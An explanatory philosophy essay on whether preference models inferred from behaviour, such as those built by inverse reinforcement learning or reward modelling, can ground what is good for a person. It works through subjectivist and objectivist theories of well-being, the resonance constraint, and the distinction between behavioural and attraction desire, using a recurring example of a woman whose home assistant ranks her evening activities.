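# Whether preferences inferred from behaviour can ground what is good for a person

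## The question and the terms it uses

Economists and AI researchers often infer what people want from what they do. AI engineers fit a model to people's choices and then build systems that act on the model. Philosophers have long asked what makes something good for a person, and according to one influential family of theories, the person's own wants and likings do. Together, these lines of work raise the question of whether a model of someone's preferences could be part of what makes things good for that person, or can only help others find out what is.

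Suppose a home assistant records what a woman called Ruth does each evening after dinner. Most nights she watches a crime series. About once a week she rings her sister, and now and then she plays the piano. After three months the software ranks the series first and starts playing an episode at eight without being asked. The episode might be good for Ruth because it ranks first. Or the ranking might be evidence that the episode is good for her, for reasons unrelated to the software. It is also possible that neither is true, since she may watch because she is too tired to cross the room to the piano, and get nothing out of it.

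### What is good for a person

"Well-being" in philosophy means what is good in itself for a person. In everyday speech the word tends to refer to health, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats as at most one constituent of it. The phrase "in itself" excludes whatever is good only as a means. Heathwood (2014) gives the example of medicine in *Faring Well and Getting What You Want*, since taking it benefits people only through its effects on their health. Heathwood thinks that bodily health, too, is good for us only because of what it leads to. That claim is more contentious, but the distinction does not depend on it.

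The phrase "for a person" excludes moral goodness. In another of Heathwood's examples, a bystander saves a child from a flash flood but drowns. Her act is admirable and greatly benefits the child, but it does not benefit her. A person can also excel at something without being better off for it. Someone with an amazing talent for basketball may find the game repetitive and get nothing out of it. If Ruth plays the piano beautifully but it bores her, her playing may have value without making her life go better for her.

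"Happiness" ordinarily means a feeling, often contentment and often brief, though philosophers have sometimes used the word for well-being itself. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. They may be right, but this is a theory of well-being, and the definition of well-being leaves open whether it is true. Ruth's contentment at ten o'clock does not by itself settle whether the evening was good for her.

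A pro-attitude is a favourable state of mind toward something, such as desiring, liking or valuing it. Theorists disagree about which of these states matters to what is good for a person. Heathwood chooses desire, and suspects that desire is part of the others. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* starts from taking pleasure in things. On this view, if someone takes pleasure in owning a cat, owning the cat is good for that person, in addition to any goodness in the pleasure itself.

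Subjectivism is the view that things are good for a person because of that person's pro-attitudes. If Ruth has no favourable attitude of the relevant kind toward playing the piano, then playing it is not good in itself for her. (Many subjectivists count the attitudes she would have under better conditions, with more information for instance, as well as or instead of those she has.)

Objectivism is the view that some things are good for a person regardless of that person's attitudes toward them. On such a view, knowledge or friendship could improve Ruth's life even if she had no interest in it and it brought her nothing else she wanted.

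Both sides can agree that people tend to want what is good for them. They disagree about whether, as Heathwood puts it, we want things because it is good to have them, or it is good to have them because we want them. The dispute is only about well-being. Heathwood is a subjectivist about what benefits a person and an objectivist about morality, and sees no tension between the two.

### Making something good, and indicating that it is

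Philosophers call the relation that "because" expresses in those definitions grounding. If A grounds B, then A makes it the case that B. In everyday English, "grounds" can also mean evidence, as when a detective has grounds for suspecting someone, but the detective's evidence does not make the suspect guilty. Below, "ground" always has the philosophical sense, and evidence is called "evidence".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) explains grounding with the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. Picketing is not the same thing as striking, since drivers can also strike by following every safety rule so carefully that little work gets done. The employer's handling of pay deductions and benefits caused the strike, whereas the picketing is, in these circumstances, part of what being on strike consists in. It is only part because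 people who picket are not on strike unless they also work for the company. Philosophers therefore distinguish full grounds from partial ones. In Ruth's case, someone can think that the assistant's ranking helps to make the series good for her without thinking that the ranking is enough by itself.

Tracking is a different relation, in which one thing varies reliably with another without making it the case. A thermometer tracks the heat of a room because its reading rises and falls with the temperature. But holding a match to the bulb raises the reading without warming the room, and smashing the thermometer leaves the room as warm as before. Even a thermometer that never erred would have no part in making the room warm. Similarly, if a ranking matched what was good for Ruth on every evening of her life, the match alone would not show whether the ranking made those things good for her or only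 tracked what was good for her.

Causal influence is easy to mistake for grounding. If the thermometer were wired to a heater, its readings would affect the room's temperature. Ruth's assistant might affect her preferences in a similar way, if an episode every night at eight gave her a taste for crime drama that she never had before. The software would then be one cause of her liking the series, but a subjectivist would still say that the liking is what makes the series good for her. The same distinction applies to a strike, which is caused by a pay dispute but consists in the picketing.

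A similar contrast appears in welfare economics. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes theories on which satisfying preferences constitutes welfare from an "evidential" account, on which it only provides evidence for welfare. The evidential account comes from the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, who argue that when people aim at their own benefit and judge it well, their preferences are "reliable indicators" of what is good for them. An objectivist can also accept this account. Someone who believes that friendship is good for everybody, whether or not they want it, may still consult Ruth's call history to learn which friendships she has found worth keeping.

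Two theorists can agree on everything that is good for Ruth and still disagree about why those things are good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hedonist and a desire theorist might both list pleasant experiences, but the hedonist would explain their value by their pleasantness and the desire theorist by the fact that they satisfy a desire. A ranking inferred from Ruth's behaviour gives at most a candidate list of what is good for her. Whether it could also help explain why those things are good for her is a harder question, which a correct list would not answer.

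### From choices to a preference model

Preferences are inferred from choice data, which record what a person did and, ideally, what else the person could have done. Examples include Ruth's log, a shopper's receipt, and a record of a driver's steering on a stretch of motorway. Economists were the first to build a theory on such records. Their revealed-preference theory derives a person's ranking of options from that person's choices.

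AI researchers usually want more information than a ranking provides, so they use a reward function. This gives a number to each state or action, and the researcher models the person as trying to make the total as large as possible over time. An hour of scales might get a low number by itself but still be worth it to Ruth because it lets her play properly on later evenings. A reward function can represent this, while a simple ordering of single evenings may not.

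Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the rewards, and the machine finds behaviour that earns a lot of them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the inverse problem for behaviour that is already optimal. For Ruth, this means assuming that she picks what is best by her own standards every night. Even then, more than one reward function will usually fit what she does. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes IRL and the economists' project as similar in spirit, since both treat observed choices as a source of information about underlying preferences.

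A preference model is any representation of a person's preferences inferred from their behaviour. The term covers the assistant's simple ranking of Ruth's evenings as well as a learned reward function.

One reason to infer a reward function, rather than have a machine copy what people do, is that copied behaviour suits only the circumstances it came from. An assistant that had only memorised Ruth's routine would start the crime series even on the night her sister came to dinner. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Another reason is that people find it hard to write down their own objectives. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of a good driver, who balances several aims at once and would struggle to specify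 exactly how much of one to give up for another.

That difficulty brought preference inference into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human aims and values. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that the usual way of building AI, in which people fix an objective and a machine pursues it, breaks down outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. His main example is the software that selects content on social media, which is typically designed to maximise clicks or something similar. Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is their ultimate source of information about them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) turned the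 idea into a formal game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start.

Russell treats behaviour as evidence about preferences. His proposal does not require that behaviour, or the machine's estimate of it, make anything good. It also leaves open why realising someone's preferences would benefit that person.

Language models gave the approach a much wider use. No rule determines whether a reply to a question was helpful, in the way that the rules of a board game determine who has won. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision problem without a reward function, which developers have to construct from human data. According to Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating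 Humans*, developers typically use behavioural data in one of two ways. They train the model to reproduce expert demonstrations, which does not give them an explicit reward function, or they collect judgments about which of two replies is better and use those to train a reward model or to adjust the language model directly. The people who make these judgments are assessing replies, often to questions that somebody else asked, so their choices are an even less accurate record of what is good for them than Ruth's evenings are of what is good for her.

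### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Researchers do not always distinguish between the terms they use for preferences. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that an agent's preferences are also called payoffs, values, goals, desires, utility function and reward function. Treating these terms as interchangeable does little harm when predicting what someone will do next, but it does more when judging what is good for them, because a desire is a state of mind and a reward function is something an engineer fits to a record of behaviour. Loose usage can therefore confuse three different claims, about which reward function fits a person's behaviour, what that person wants, and what is good for them.

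Subjectivism is the claim that a person's attitudes ground what is good for that person. In *Subjective Theories of Well-Being*, Woodard describes such theories as explaining what makes something good for a person in terms of that person's psychological states. Subjectivism does not imply that behaviour shows those states. For example, Ruth may long to play the piano every night but leave it shut because her hands hurt.

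A further claim is that a person's behaviour grounds what is good for them, so that the series is good for Ruth because she picks it. Ruth might love the series, or it might leave her cold and she might put it on to drown out the couple arguing upstairs. The log of her picks would be the same in both cases. If picking the series makes it good for her, it is equally good for her in both, whereas a subjectivist can say that she gains something from the series itself only if she loves it. An economist who defines preferring as choosing will deny that her preferences differ between the two cases, but that definition needs its own defence. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, considers revealed preferences as a target for AI and finds that what is good for us can differ systematically from them.

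The claim that a model of behaviour grounds a person's good goes further. Suppose two companies fit models to the same three months of Ruth's evenings. One model takes her picks at face value and ranks the series first, while the other allows for tiredness and ranks the piano first. If the model running in her house helps to make things good for her, then what is good for Ruth depends in part on which company she bought from. Anyone who finds that absurd, but still thinks a model partly grounds her good, has to say which model counts and why.

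According to subjectivism, Ruth's attitudes make things good for her, but it does not follow that a model of her behaviour does too. The inference is tempting because her behaviour reveals her attitudes and the model captures her behaviour. In the ordinary sense of these words, "reveals" means that her behaviour is evidence of her attitudes, and "captures" means that the model represents her behaviour accurately. Similarly, a thermometer tracks the heat that makes a room stuffy, but it does not cause the stuffiness.

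## The subjectivist condition on what is good for a person

Subjectivists hold that a person's attitudes make things good for that person. Whether anything else, such as a model of the person's behaviour, could also make things good for them depends on exactly how attitudes are supposed to do so. In *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, Kelley (2021) formulates subjectivism as the view that something is basically good for a person, meaning good in itself, "if and only if, because, and to the extent that" the person values it under the proper conditions. "Values" and "proper conditions" are placeholders, which one subjectivist might fill with finding something appealing and another with wanting it after learning all the facts.

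### Necessity, sufficiency and explanation

"If and only if" combines two claims. The necessity claim is that nothing is basically good for Ruth unless she has the right attitude toward it. The sufficiency claim is that the right attitude is enough. If Ruth has that attitude toward an evening at the piano, and the evening takes place, it is basically good for her, whether or not playing the piano is difficult, admirable or beautiful.

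Philosophers disagree about which of these claims is the core of subjectivism. L. W. Sumner defined subjective theories by the necessity claim and classed any theory that rejects it as objective. Sobel, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, argued that Sumner had not fully succeeded in distinguishing the two kinds of theory. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, gives priority to the sufficiency claim, counting a theory as at least partly subjective if a person can make some things good for herself by caring about them in the right way. Suppose that, on some theory, Ruth benefits from whatever she loves and also from knowledge, whether or not she loves it. Sumner would call this theory objective, while Van Weelden would call it partly subjective.

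The phrase "to the extent that" adds a claim about how much something benefits a person. Heathwood reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all desire theorists agree that the stronger a desire is, the more its fulfilment benefits the person. They agree less about whether the desire's duration also matters.

The remaining part of the condition, "because", is an explanatory claim. On this claim, the evening at the piano is good for Ruth because she has the right attitude toward it. Even if attitudes and goodness always go together, it does not follow that the attitudes explain the goodness.

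A philosopher might believe that friendship, knowledge and music are good for everyone, whatever anyone's attitudes, and that perfectly rational people would recognise this and want only those three things for their own sake. Suppose "the right attitude" means wanting something for its own sake when perfectly rational. Necessity then holds, because Ruth would want whatever is basically good for her, and sufficiency holds too, because whatever she would want in this way is basically good for her. But the philosopher is an objectivist, since she thinks a perfectly rational Ruth would want friendship because it is good for her, just as an accurate thermometer reads 20 degrees because the room is at 20 degrees.

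Subjectivists who appeal to ideal conditions therefore have to describe them carefully. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, allows only "procedural" idealisation, which may require a person to be well informed or to have coherent preferences, but may not presuppose that some things are more worth wanting than others. A "substantive" idealisation, which requires people to want what is worth wanting, makes the view similar to the imaginary philosopher's. Sobel admits that the distinction is hard to spell out. Counting only the desires that Ruth has on Tuesdays while wearing a hat would presuppose nothing about what is worth wanting, but it would be an arbitrary way to find out what she really cares about.

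### The question from the *Euthyphro*

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether those things are pious because the gods love them. Someone can be certain that the gods love all and only pious things and still not know the answer. Sobel sees a question of the same form in the dispute about well-being, and subjectivists answer that things are good for a person because that person values them.

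Subjectivists about what is good for a person need not be subjectivists about everything. Sobel, like Heathwood, makes an exception for morality, since nobody's approval could make cruelty right. He thinks subjectivism is far more plausible for matters that concern one individual. Chocolate ice cream may well be better for him than vanilla because he likes it better. He is less tempted to say that it is better for him because he believes it is, so he looks for the relevant attitude among likings and wants, which are neither true nor false. Other subjectivists allow the relevant attitude to be a belief. Kelley attributes to the philosopher Dale Dorsey the view that valuing something consists in the fact that one would, under the proper conditions, believe it to be good for oneself.

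A related distinction separates lists of what is good for people from accounts of why those things are good. In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, Fletcher (2013) calls the first enumerative theories and the second explanatory theories. He compares them to the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, and the divine command theory, on which acts are wrong because God forbids them. His own theory lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. The desire theory is explanatory because it gives the condition under which something is good for a person and leaves open what meets it. One could turn it into the list "all and only the things that she desires", but Fletcher calls this a "spare wheel" because it is uninformative until we know what she desires.

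A theory can include both a list and an explanation. Fletcher's example is Aristotle, who lists the parts of a good human life and connects them with the human function. A theorist can also give a list and deny that there is any further explanation. For example, a hedonist might think the goodness of pleasure is a basic fact.

Fletcher argues that hedonism is not a subjective theory, although it is often taken for one because pleasure is a state of mind. Fletcher's example is an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic feels some pleasure anyway, hedonists have to say that it is good for him, although he does not want it. Some hedonists answer that pleasure consists partly of a desire for the sensation one is having. But the ascetic does not want to be in this combined state of sensation and desire either, and a hedonist still counts it as good for him.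 *A Hedonic Subjectivism* avoids the problem by using the pleasure to explain why its object, such as owning a cat, is good for the person.

A good can depend on attitudes in two ways. Ruth could not be friends with her sister without being fond of her, so she could not have the good of friendship without a favourable attitude. An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good can accept this, because on that view the fondness helps to make the relationship a friendship but does not make friendship good for Ruth. A subjectivist must hold that the attitude also makes the friendship good for her.

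### The attitude and the thing that has value

Suppose Ruth wants her sister to call, and her sister does. What is basically good for Ruth might be the call itself, or it might be the combination of her wanting the call and getting it. Van Weelden calls the first answer the object view and the second the combo view. The two views can imply the same level of well-being for Ruth, because on both, her well-being rises by the same amount whenever she gets what she wants. But they differ on which things are good for her and why.

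On the object view, the call is good for Ruth because she wants it. Her desire confers value on something that may have nothing to do with her own mind. On the combo view, what has value is the combination of the call and her desire for it. Ruth's wanting the combination cannot be what makes it good, because she may be thinking only about her sister. Combo theorists hold that getting what one wants is good for people whether or not they also want to be in that state. Van Weelden calls this problem "creeping objectivism" and concludes that the combo view is an objective list with one entry, desire satisfaction.

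A combo theorist might reply that Ruth also desires that her desires be fulfilled. That would explain why the combination is good for her, but the fulfilment of this second desire would need the same kind of explanation, which would require a third desire, and so on. The reply also seems irrelevant, because whether the call is good for Ruth does not seem to depend on whether she has a general wish to get what she wants. A combo theorist could also accept the objectivist label and keep the theory, since Van Weelden's argument is about how to classify the combo view, not whether it is true.

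The object view needs an account of how an attitude can make something good without being part of what is good. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen offered one in 2000, using the term "constitutive grounds". *Subjectivism and the Framework of Constitutive Grounds* (Garcia and Green Werkmäster 2018) quotes their analogy with chess. A move is admissible because of the move itself and the position on the board, but those facts matter only because of the conventions that define chess, which are not on the board. Similarly, the sister's call may be good because of her jokes and the family gossip, the features for which Ruth likes it. If someone asked Ruth why the call was worth having, she would mention the jokes and not her own liking. Her liking is the constitutive ground because it makes those features important for her.

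Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen were discussing value in general, and one of their points fits well-being less well. Critics object that if attitudes ground value, then different attitudes would have made different things valuable. Defenders of the framework can answer that people's actual attitudes fix what is valuable in every possible situation, so knowledge would still be valuable in a world where nobody cared for it. Applied to Ruth, that answer could imply that the crime series would have been good for her even if she had hated it. Garcia and Green Werkmäster suggest avoiding this by noting that our actual attitudes can take other people's into account. For example, we may not favour an abundance of ice cream in a world where nobody likes it. Most subjectivists about well-being have a simpler response, which is to accept that the series would not have been good for Ruth if she had hated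 it.

Garcia and Green Werkmäster also object that the framework describes constitutive grounds mostly by what they are not. The grounds need not have value themselves or be among the features that make an object good. This leaves unexplained how attitudes determine value. They propose that for something to be good is for there to be reasons to favour it, and that attitudes make certain facts count as reasons. For example, the fact that her sister makes her laugh is a reason for Ruth to welcome the call, and it is a reason because of what Ruth cares about. This is more informative, though one can still ask how caring about something turns a fact into a reason. They take the relation to be one of explanation but leave open exactly how to understand it.

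Frugé, in *Structuring Wellbeing*, illustrates a similar structure with a legal example. If a town bans buildings of more than five storeys, a taller building's height makes it illegal, and the law makes height have this effect. Frugé calls the height a ground of the illegality and the law a "connection" between the two. On his theory of well-being, friendship may ground an improvement in Ruth's life, while her valuing of friendship is the connection. He therefore calls himself an objectivist about grounds and a subjectivist about connections. He treats the connection as a further case of grounding, because Ruth's valuing of friendship makes it the case that friendship benefits her. Anyone who claims that something other than an attitude, such as a preference model, grounds what is good for a person would have to say whether its role is like that of the building's height or that of the law.

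Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, return to the *Euthyphro* to distinguish the theories. On their "Revised Euthyphronic View", a theory is subjectivist because of the role it gives to "warrantless" attitudes in grounding well-being. An attitude is warrantless, roughly, when the value of its object does not already call for it, as when someone likes chocolate more than vanilla. On this view, the imaginary philosopher who listed friendship, knowledge and music is not a subjectivist. A perfectly rational person's desires would match the philosopher's list exactly, but the value of those three things would warrant every one of the desires, so warrantless attitudes play no role in her theory. Wall and Sobel argue that the choice of dividing line also changes how much force the familiar arguments for and against subjectivism have.

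### The argument that a person's good must engage that person

The best-known argument for subjectivism comes from Peter Railton, who wrote in 1986 that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". He thought that denying this meant accepting an "intolerably alienated" idea of someone's good. Philosophers now call this the resonance constraint. Heathwood suspects that many people accept it because it simply seems right. It is hard to believe that we could benefit Ruth by giving her things that do not impress her and never will.

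Railton's claim gives a necessary condition for something to be good for a person, but doesn't explain why it is good for them. The imaginary philosopher can accept the claim, since she thinks a rational and aware Ruth would find friendship attractive. Getting from resonance to subjectivism requires the further claim that attitudes best explain why good things engage the people they are good for. Objectivists can explain this instead by saying that rational and aware people notice what is good for them.

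Sobel finds Railton's claim convincing but thinks opponents could fairly say that using it as a premise begs the question. He proposes a narrower premise, the Minimal Resonance Constraint, which covers only matters of mere taste. If someone is choosing between flannel and cotton pyjamas just to please himself, the flannel pair can benefit him only if he in some way likes or favours it, at least when rational and aware. The rival explanation is weakest here, because there seems to be nothing about flannel that a perceptive person would recognise as better for everyone. According to Sobel, people who reject the constraint usually do so because of examples outside matters of taste, in which attitudes seem to lack authority. He replies that attitudes might lack authority in those cases and still have it in matters of taste.

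A hedonist can say that flannel is better for Sobel because it gives him more pleasure. Heathwood replies with a dilemma. If an experience is pleasant because the person wants to be having it, then the desire theory can also account for the value of pleasure. If pleasure is just a distinctive feeling, then someone might have no interest in it, and it is not clear why that person would be better off with it. Fletcher's point about the ascetic weakens the first half of this dilemma, because even if pleasure contains a desire, a hedonist can hold that the combination of feeling and desire is good in itself. But subjectivists can then ask, as they do of every objective list, why something should benefit a person who wants no part of it.

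Other objectivists doubt that there is a single resonance constraint to argue about. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, finds four ideas in the literature: that a person's good must fit that person, that it must not alienate them, that it must not leave them emotionally cold, and that it must be good on their own authority. Alwood thinks that "fit" is a metaphor that still needs explaining, and that the appeal to authority assumes what subjectivists are trying to prove.

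Alwood argues against the ban on alienation with the case of John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. Ordinary things that John wants keep happening, and he sincerely says that they don't benefit him. A desire theorist has to say that John is benefiting without recognising it, which looks like alienation from his own good. A subjectivist could answer that John's mistake is in his beliefs about well-being, whereas resonance concerns what he wants. Alwood anticipates something like this, and allows that nobody can benefit from a thing while being *completely* alienated from it. But an objectivist hedonist can agree, because it is hard to see how anyone could be completely alienated from their own pleasure.

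The requirement that good things not leave a person cold may even favour hedonism. On the standard desire theory, a desire is fulfilled if what the person wants happens, even if she never learns of it. If Ruth wants a former pupil to do well, and he does so on another continent without her hearing of it, her desire is fulfilled but she feels nothing. Alwood thinks that the appeal of resonance lies partly in the idea that benefits have to affect experience, and the fulfilment of Ruth's desire doesn't affect hers.

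*Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) generalises these doubts into the No-Beating-Heart Challenge, named after a description of resonance as the "beating heart" of subjectivism. It argues that a statement of the resonance idea can support subjectivism only if it meets three criteria, Distinctness, Exclusiveness and Explicitness, and that no statement meets all three. Judging by their names, these criteria require the statement to differ from subjectivism itself, rule out rival theories, and avoid metaphor. Alwood's objections fit this pattern, since "authority" restates subjectivism, hedonists can accept the demand for feeling, and "fit" is a metaphor. Sobel's argument from taste relies on particular cases, which makes it less exposed to the challenge but also weakens its conclusion. It gives us reason to think that attitudes ground some of what is good for a person, but leaves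 open whether they ground the rest.

Heathwood describes a way to argue that getting what one wants is the only thing that is good for a person. One starts from the modest idea that it is at least one good thing, and then considers whether there are any others. Nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, so a desire theorist can explain why they look like universal goods. For the rare person with no interest in them at all, Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that they bring no benefit as that they do. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how well the desire theory can answer its counterexamples.

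### The objection that people can want worthless things

The most famous counterexample is John Rawls's 1971 example of a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. If he succeeds, a simple desire theory implies that his life is going very well, but many people think he is wasting it. According to *The Elements of Well-Being*, an objective list theorist can say that a life full of pleasure and fulfilled desires may still be of low quality because it lacks goods such as friendship, knowledge and significant achievement. The example challenges the claim that having the right attitude is sufficient for benefit, since the grass counter has the attitude but does not seem to benefit.

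Derek Parfit imagines someone who thinks as carefully as possible and still does not care now about avoiding agony in the future. Surely this person has a reason to avoid it anyway. Parfit grants that people necessarily mind agony while they are in it, so a subjectivist about well-being can say that the agony will be bad for the person when it comes. Whether the person has a reason to avoid it today is a harder question, but it concerns reasons for action more than well-being.

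Sobel answers that ideal deliberation can include caring now about what one will care about later. An obvious objection is that this brings in an objective value under another name. He replies that the principle recommends nothing in particular until the person begins to care about one thing rather than another, and that this initial caring needs no outside justification.

Sobel replies to the grass counter example by filling in the story. The man is a problem for subjectivists who appeal to informed attitudes only if he knows exactly what a life with friends and more varied work would be like, still prefers his lawns, and never regrets it. Described this way, he is no longer obviously worse off than he would be at the cocktail party. Sobel also suspects that our judgments about such people are unreliable, because nearly everyone we know has other concerns, and we seldom think hard about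 what life would be like for someone who does not. This is a reason for caution about the example, but it does not show that the grass counter's life is good, and Sobel admits that subjectivists have more work to do here.

Idealising desires would remove some worthless ones, since some grass counters would lose interest in grass if they were better informed. But a procedural idealisation cannot guarantee this, and a substantive one that excluded grass counting as unworthy would give up the explanatory claim. *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good* (Shogenji 2025) outlines a theory on which attitudes ground well-being but which can still provide objective guidance about it. As the title suggests, this includes guidance about which values a person would do well to change. Such a theory could imply that the grass counter would be better off with other interests, without first assuming that his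 present one is worthless.

Others combine subjective and objective value. Sobel and Wall, in *A Robust Hybrid Theory of Well-Being* (2021), give each a broad role of its own. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *Hybrid Goods*, discuss the grass counter and friendship, and describe goods whose value comes partly from a person's warrantless attitudes and partly from objective features. A hybrid theorist can say that the grass counter benefits from counting because he loves it, but would benefit more from loving something with value of its own. If some objective goods also benefit people who do not care about them, the necessity claim fails. A person's attitudes would still explain some of what is good for them. That claim is weaker than the condition Kelley states, but it is as much as the examples of ice cream and pyjamas support.

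## Which attitudes count: choosing, being attracted, and wanting under ideal conditions

If a person's attitudes ground at least some of what is good for them, subjectivists still have to say which attitudes do so. Their answer affects how much we could learn about what is good for Ruth by observing her behaviour. If wanting to watch the crime series is just being disposed to put it on, then her putting it on in the evenings for three months is very good evidence that she wants to watch it. If wanting to watch it means finding it appealing, the evidence is weaker, because tired people often put on things that hardly appeal to them.

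### Two senses of "want"

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, argues that "want" and "desire" are ambiguous. In one sense, behavioural desire, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, for any reason. In the other sense, people want what they find appealing, and tend to be enthusiastic about it or to look forward to it with pleasure. Heathwood calls this desire "in the genuine-attraction sense", or attraction desire for short.

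In an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, a man has worked indoors all morning and badly wants to go for a walk. Then a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company. He spends the afternoon with the acquaintance but would say, if asked, that he did not want to visit him at all. Someone might object that he was free to go for the walk, so he must have wanted the visit more. Both remarks sound true, but they contradict each other if "want" means the same thing in each. The man wanted the visit most in the behavioural sense, because he chose it, even though in the attraction sense he wanted the walk and had no desire for the visit.

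Derek Parfit made the same point with an example of two friends deciding how to spend a day together. One says, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do", and adds that he wants them to do what the other wants. His remark makes sense, but it would be a contradiction if "want" had only one meaning.

Heathwood finds similar distinctions in about a dozen other philosophers, from Hume, who contrasted calm and violent passions, to David Lewis, who contrasted cold and warm desires. Most of this work is not about well-being, so desire theorists probably did not invent the distinction to escape objections. Attraction desires include much more than bodily urges, since people can have them toward a job offer or an election result.

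The strength of a behavioural desire depends on hypothetical choices. If Ruth has five ways to spend an evening, the one she would choose is by definition the one she wants most, the one she would choose if that were unavailable comes second, and so on. This ranks the five options but does not show how much more she wants one than another. That matters to any subjectivist who holds that things benefit a person to the extent that the person wants them. The strength of an attraction desire, by contrast, is the degree to which the thing appeals to her, so her second choice might appeal to her nearly as much as her first, or hardly at all. The two rankings can also disagree. On a night when her hands hurt, playing the piano may be the option she would choose last but the one that appeals to her most.

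### What each sense implies in difficult cases

Heathwood argues that only attraction desires are relevant to well-being, because a desire theory that counts only those gives better answers in cases that have long troubled desire theorists.

In one of these cases, two friends both badly want the last slice of a pizza, and one of them lies that he is full. He craves the slice all evening but would not change his decision, because he thinks it was right and selfless. In the behavioural sense, he most wanted to let his friend have the slice, which he did, and he still wanted that afterwards. A theory that counts behavioural desires therefore implies that he did what was best for himself, although he seems to have made a small sacrifice. In the attraction sense, he wanted the slice and did not get it, so a theory that counts attraction implies that he lost out.

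If someone diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five people, a desire theorist can explain his sacrifice without distinguishing two senses of desire, because his death prevents him from getting anything else he would have wanted. The pizza case rules out this explanation, since giving up a slice doesn't stop the person from getting what he wants later.

Other desire theorists have tried to solve the problem by excluding certain desires, such as those that concern other people or come from a sense of moral obligation. Heathwood replies that this excludes too much. If a football fan's greatest wish is for her team to win, a win seems good for her, though the wish is not about her. And if the man with the pizza loves to see his friend happy and would feel guilty about eating the slice himself, giving it away may be best for him. A theory based on attraction can allow for both cases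 without a special rule about moral desires.

Parfit's addict raises a different problem. Parfit imagines injecting someone with a drug that makes him wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. The desire would become very painful if he had to wait more than an hour, but Parfit gives him an ample supply, so he never has to. If behavioural desires count, the addict gets something he strongly wants every day for the rest of his life, and Parfit has done him a great favour. Parfit found this implausible and suggested that desire theorists count only a person's "global" desires, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. As Heathwood points out, this brings back the problem of the trolley, because the explanation of that sacrifice relied on adding up all the ordinary desires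 that the man would have fulfilled later.

If attraction desires count, the verdict depends on whether taking the drug appeals to the addict, which Parfit did not specify. If he takes it without enthusiasm, he gains nothing, but if it appeals to him, the theory implies that it benefits him. Heathwood accepts this, even if the addict wishes he were not addicted. The imagined drug has no side effects and never runs out, so giving it to someone is more like introducing him to a food that he comes to love. Not everyone will be convinced, but the remaining disagreement is about whether people can benefit from something they like but would rather not like, and no longer about the mere strength of an urge.

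In Warren Quinn's example, a man is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. Quinn argued that this state gives him no reason to turn on radios. Heathwood infers that turning them on doesn't benefit him, because if it did, he would have a reason to do it. The man wants the radios on in the behavioural sense but not in the attraction sense. If satisfying behavioural wants were good for him, a room full of silent radios would give him many chances to benefit. An observer who recorded his behaviour would find an unusually consistent preference and could easily conclude that he loved radio.

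A smoker quits and craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month, but he holds out because he knows that smoking causes cancer. Throughout the month he wanted, in the behavioural sense, not to smoke, and he did not smoke. A theory that counts behavioural desires therefore implies that he had a good month, but he would call it an awful one. Quitting may well be good for him in the long run, but the benefit comes later, when he avoids an illness. In a variant, he dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm at the end of the month and never gets that benefit. In the attraction sense, he wanted cigarettes all month and went without them, which explains why the month was bad.

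Someone might answer that the smoker wants to abstain only as a means to good health, and that a desire theory should count only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood was once tempted by this answer but now doubts it. A father may long to see top grades on his son's report card and be delighted when they arrive, even if he wants them only as a means to something he would find hard to name. Also, only the smoker's case involves a delay between effort and benefit, and the other desires in these cases can all be for things wanted for their own sake.

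In an example from Fred Feldman, Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears another visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She thinks that she wouldn't want that either, but she knows dinosaurs are extinct, so she feels neither fear nor relief. She now has one more satisfied desire than if she had spent the same day without hearing the remark, but she seems no better off. The problem is worse if choice determines how strong a desire is, because Lois would pay more to avoid being eaten than for almost anything else. Overhearing the remark would then have given her an enormous benefit. In the attraction sense of desire, she has little or no desire about dinosaurs and so gains little or nothing.

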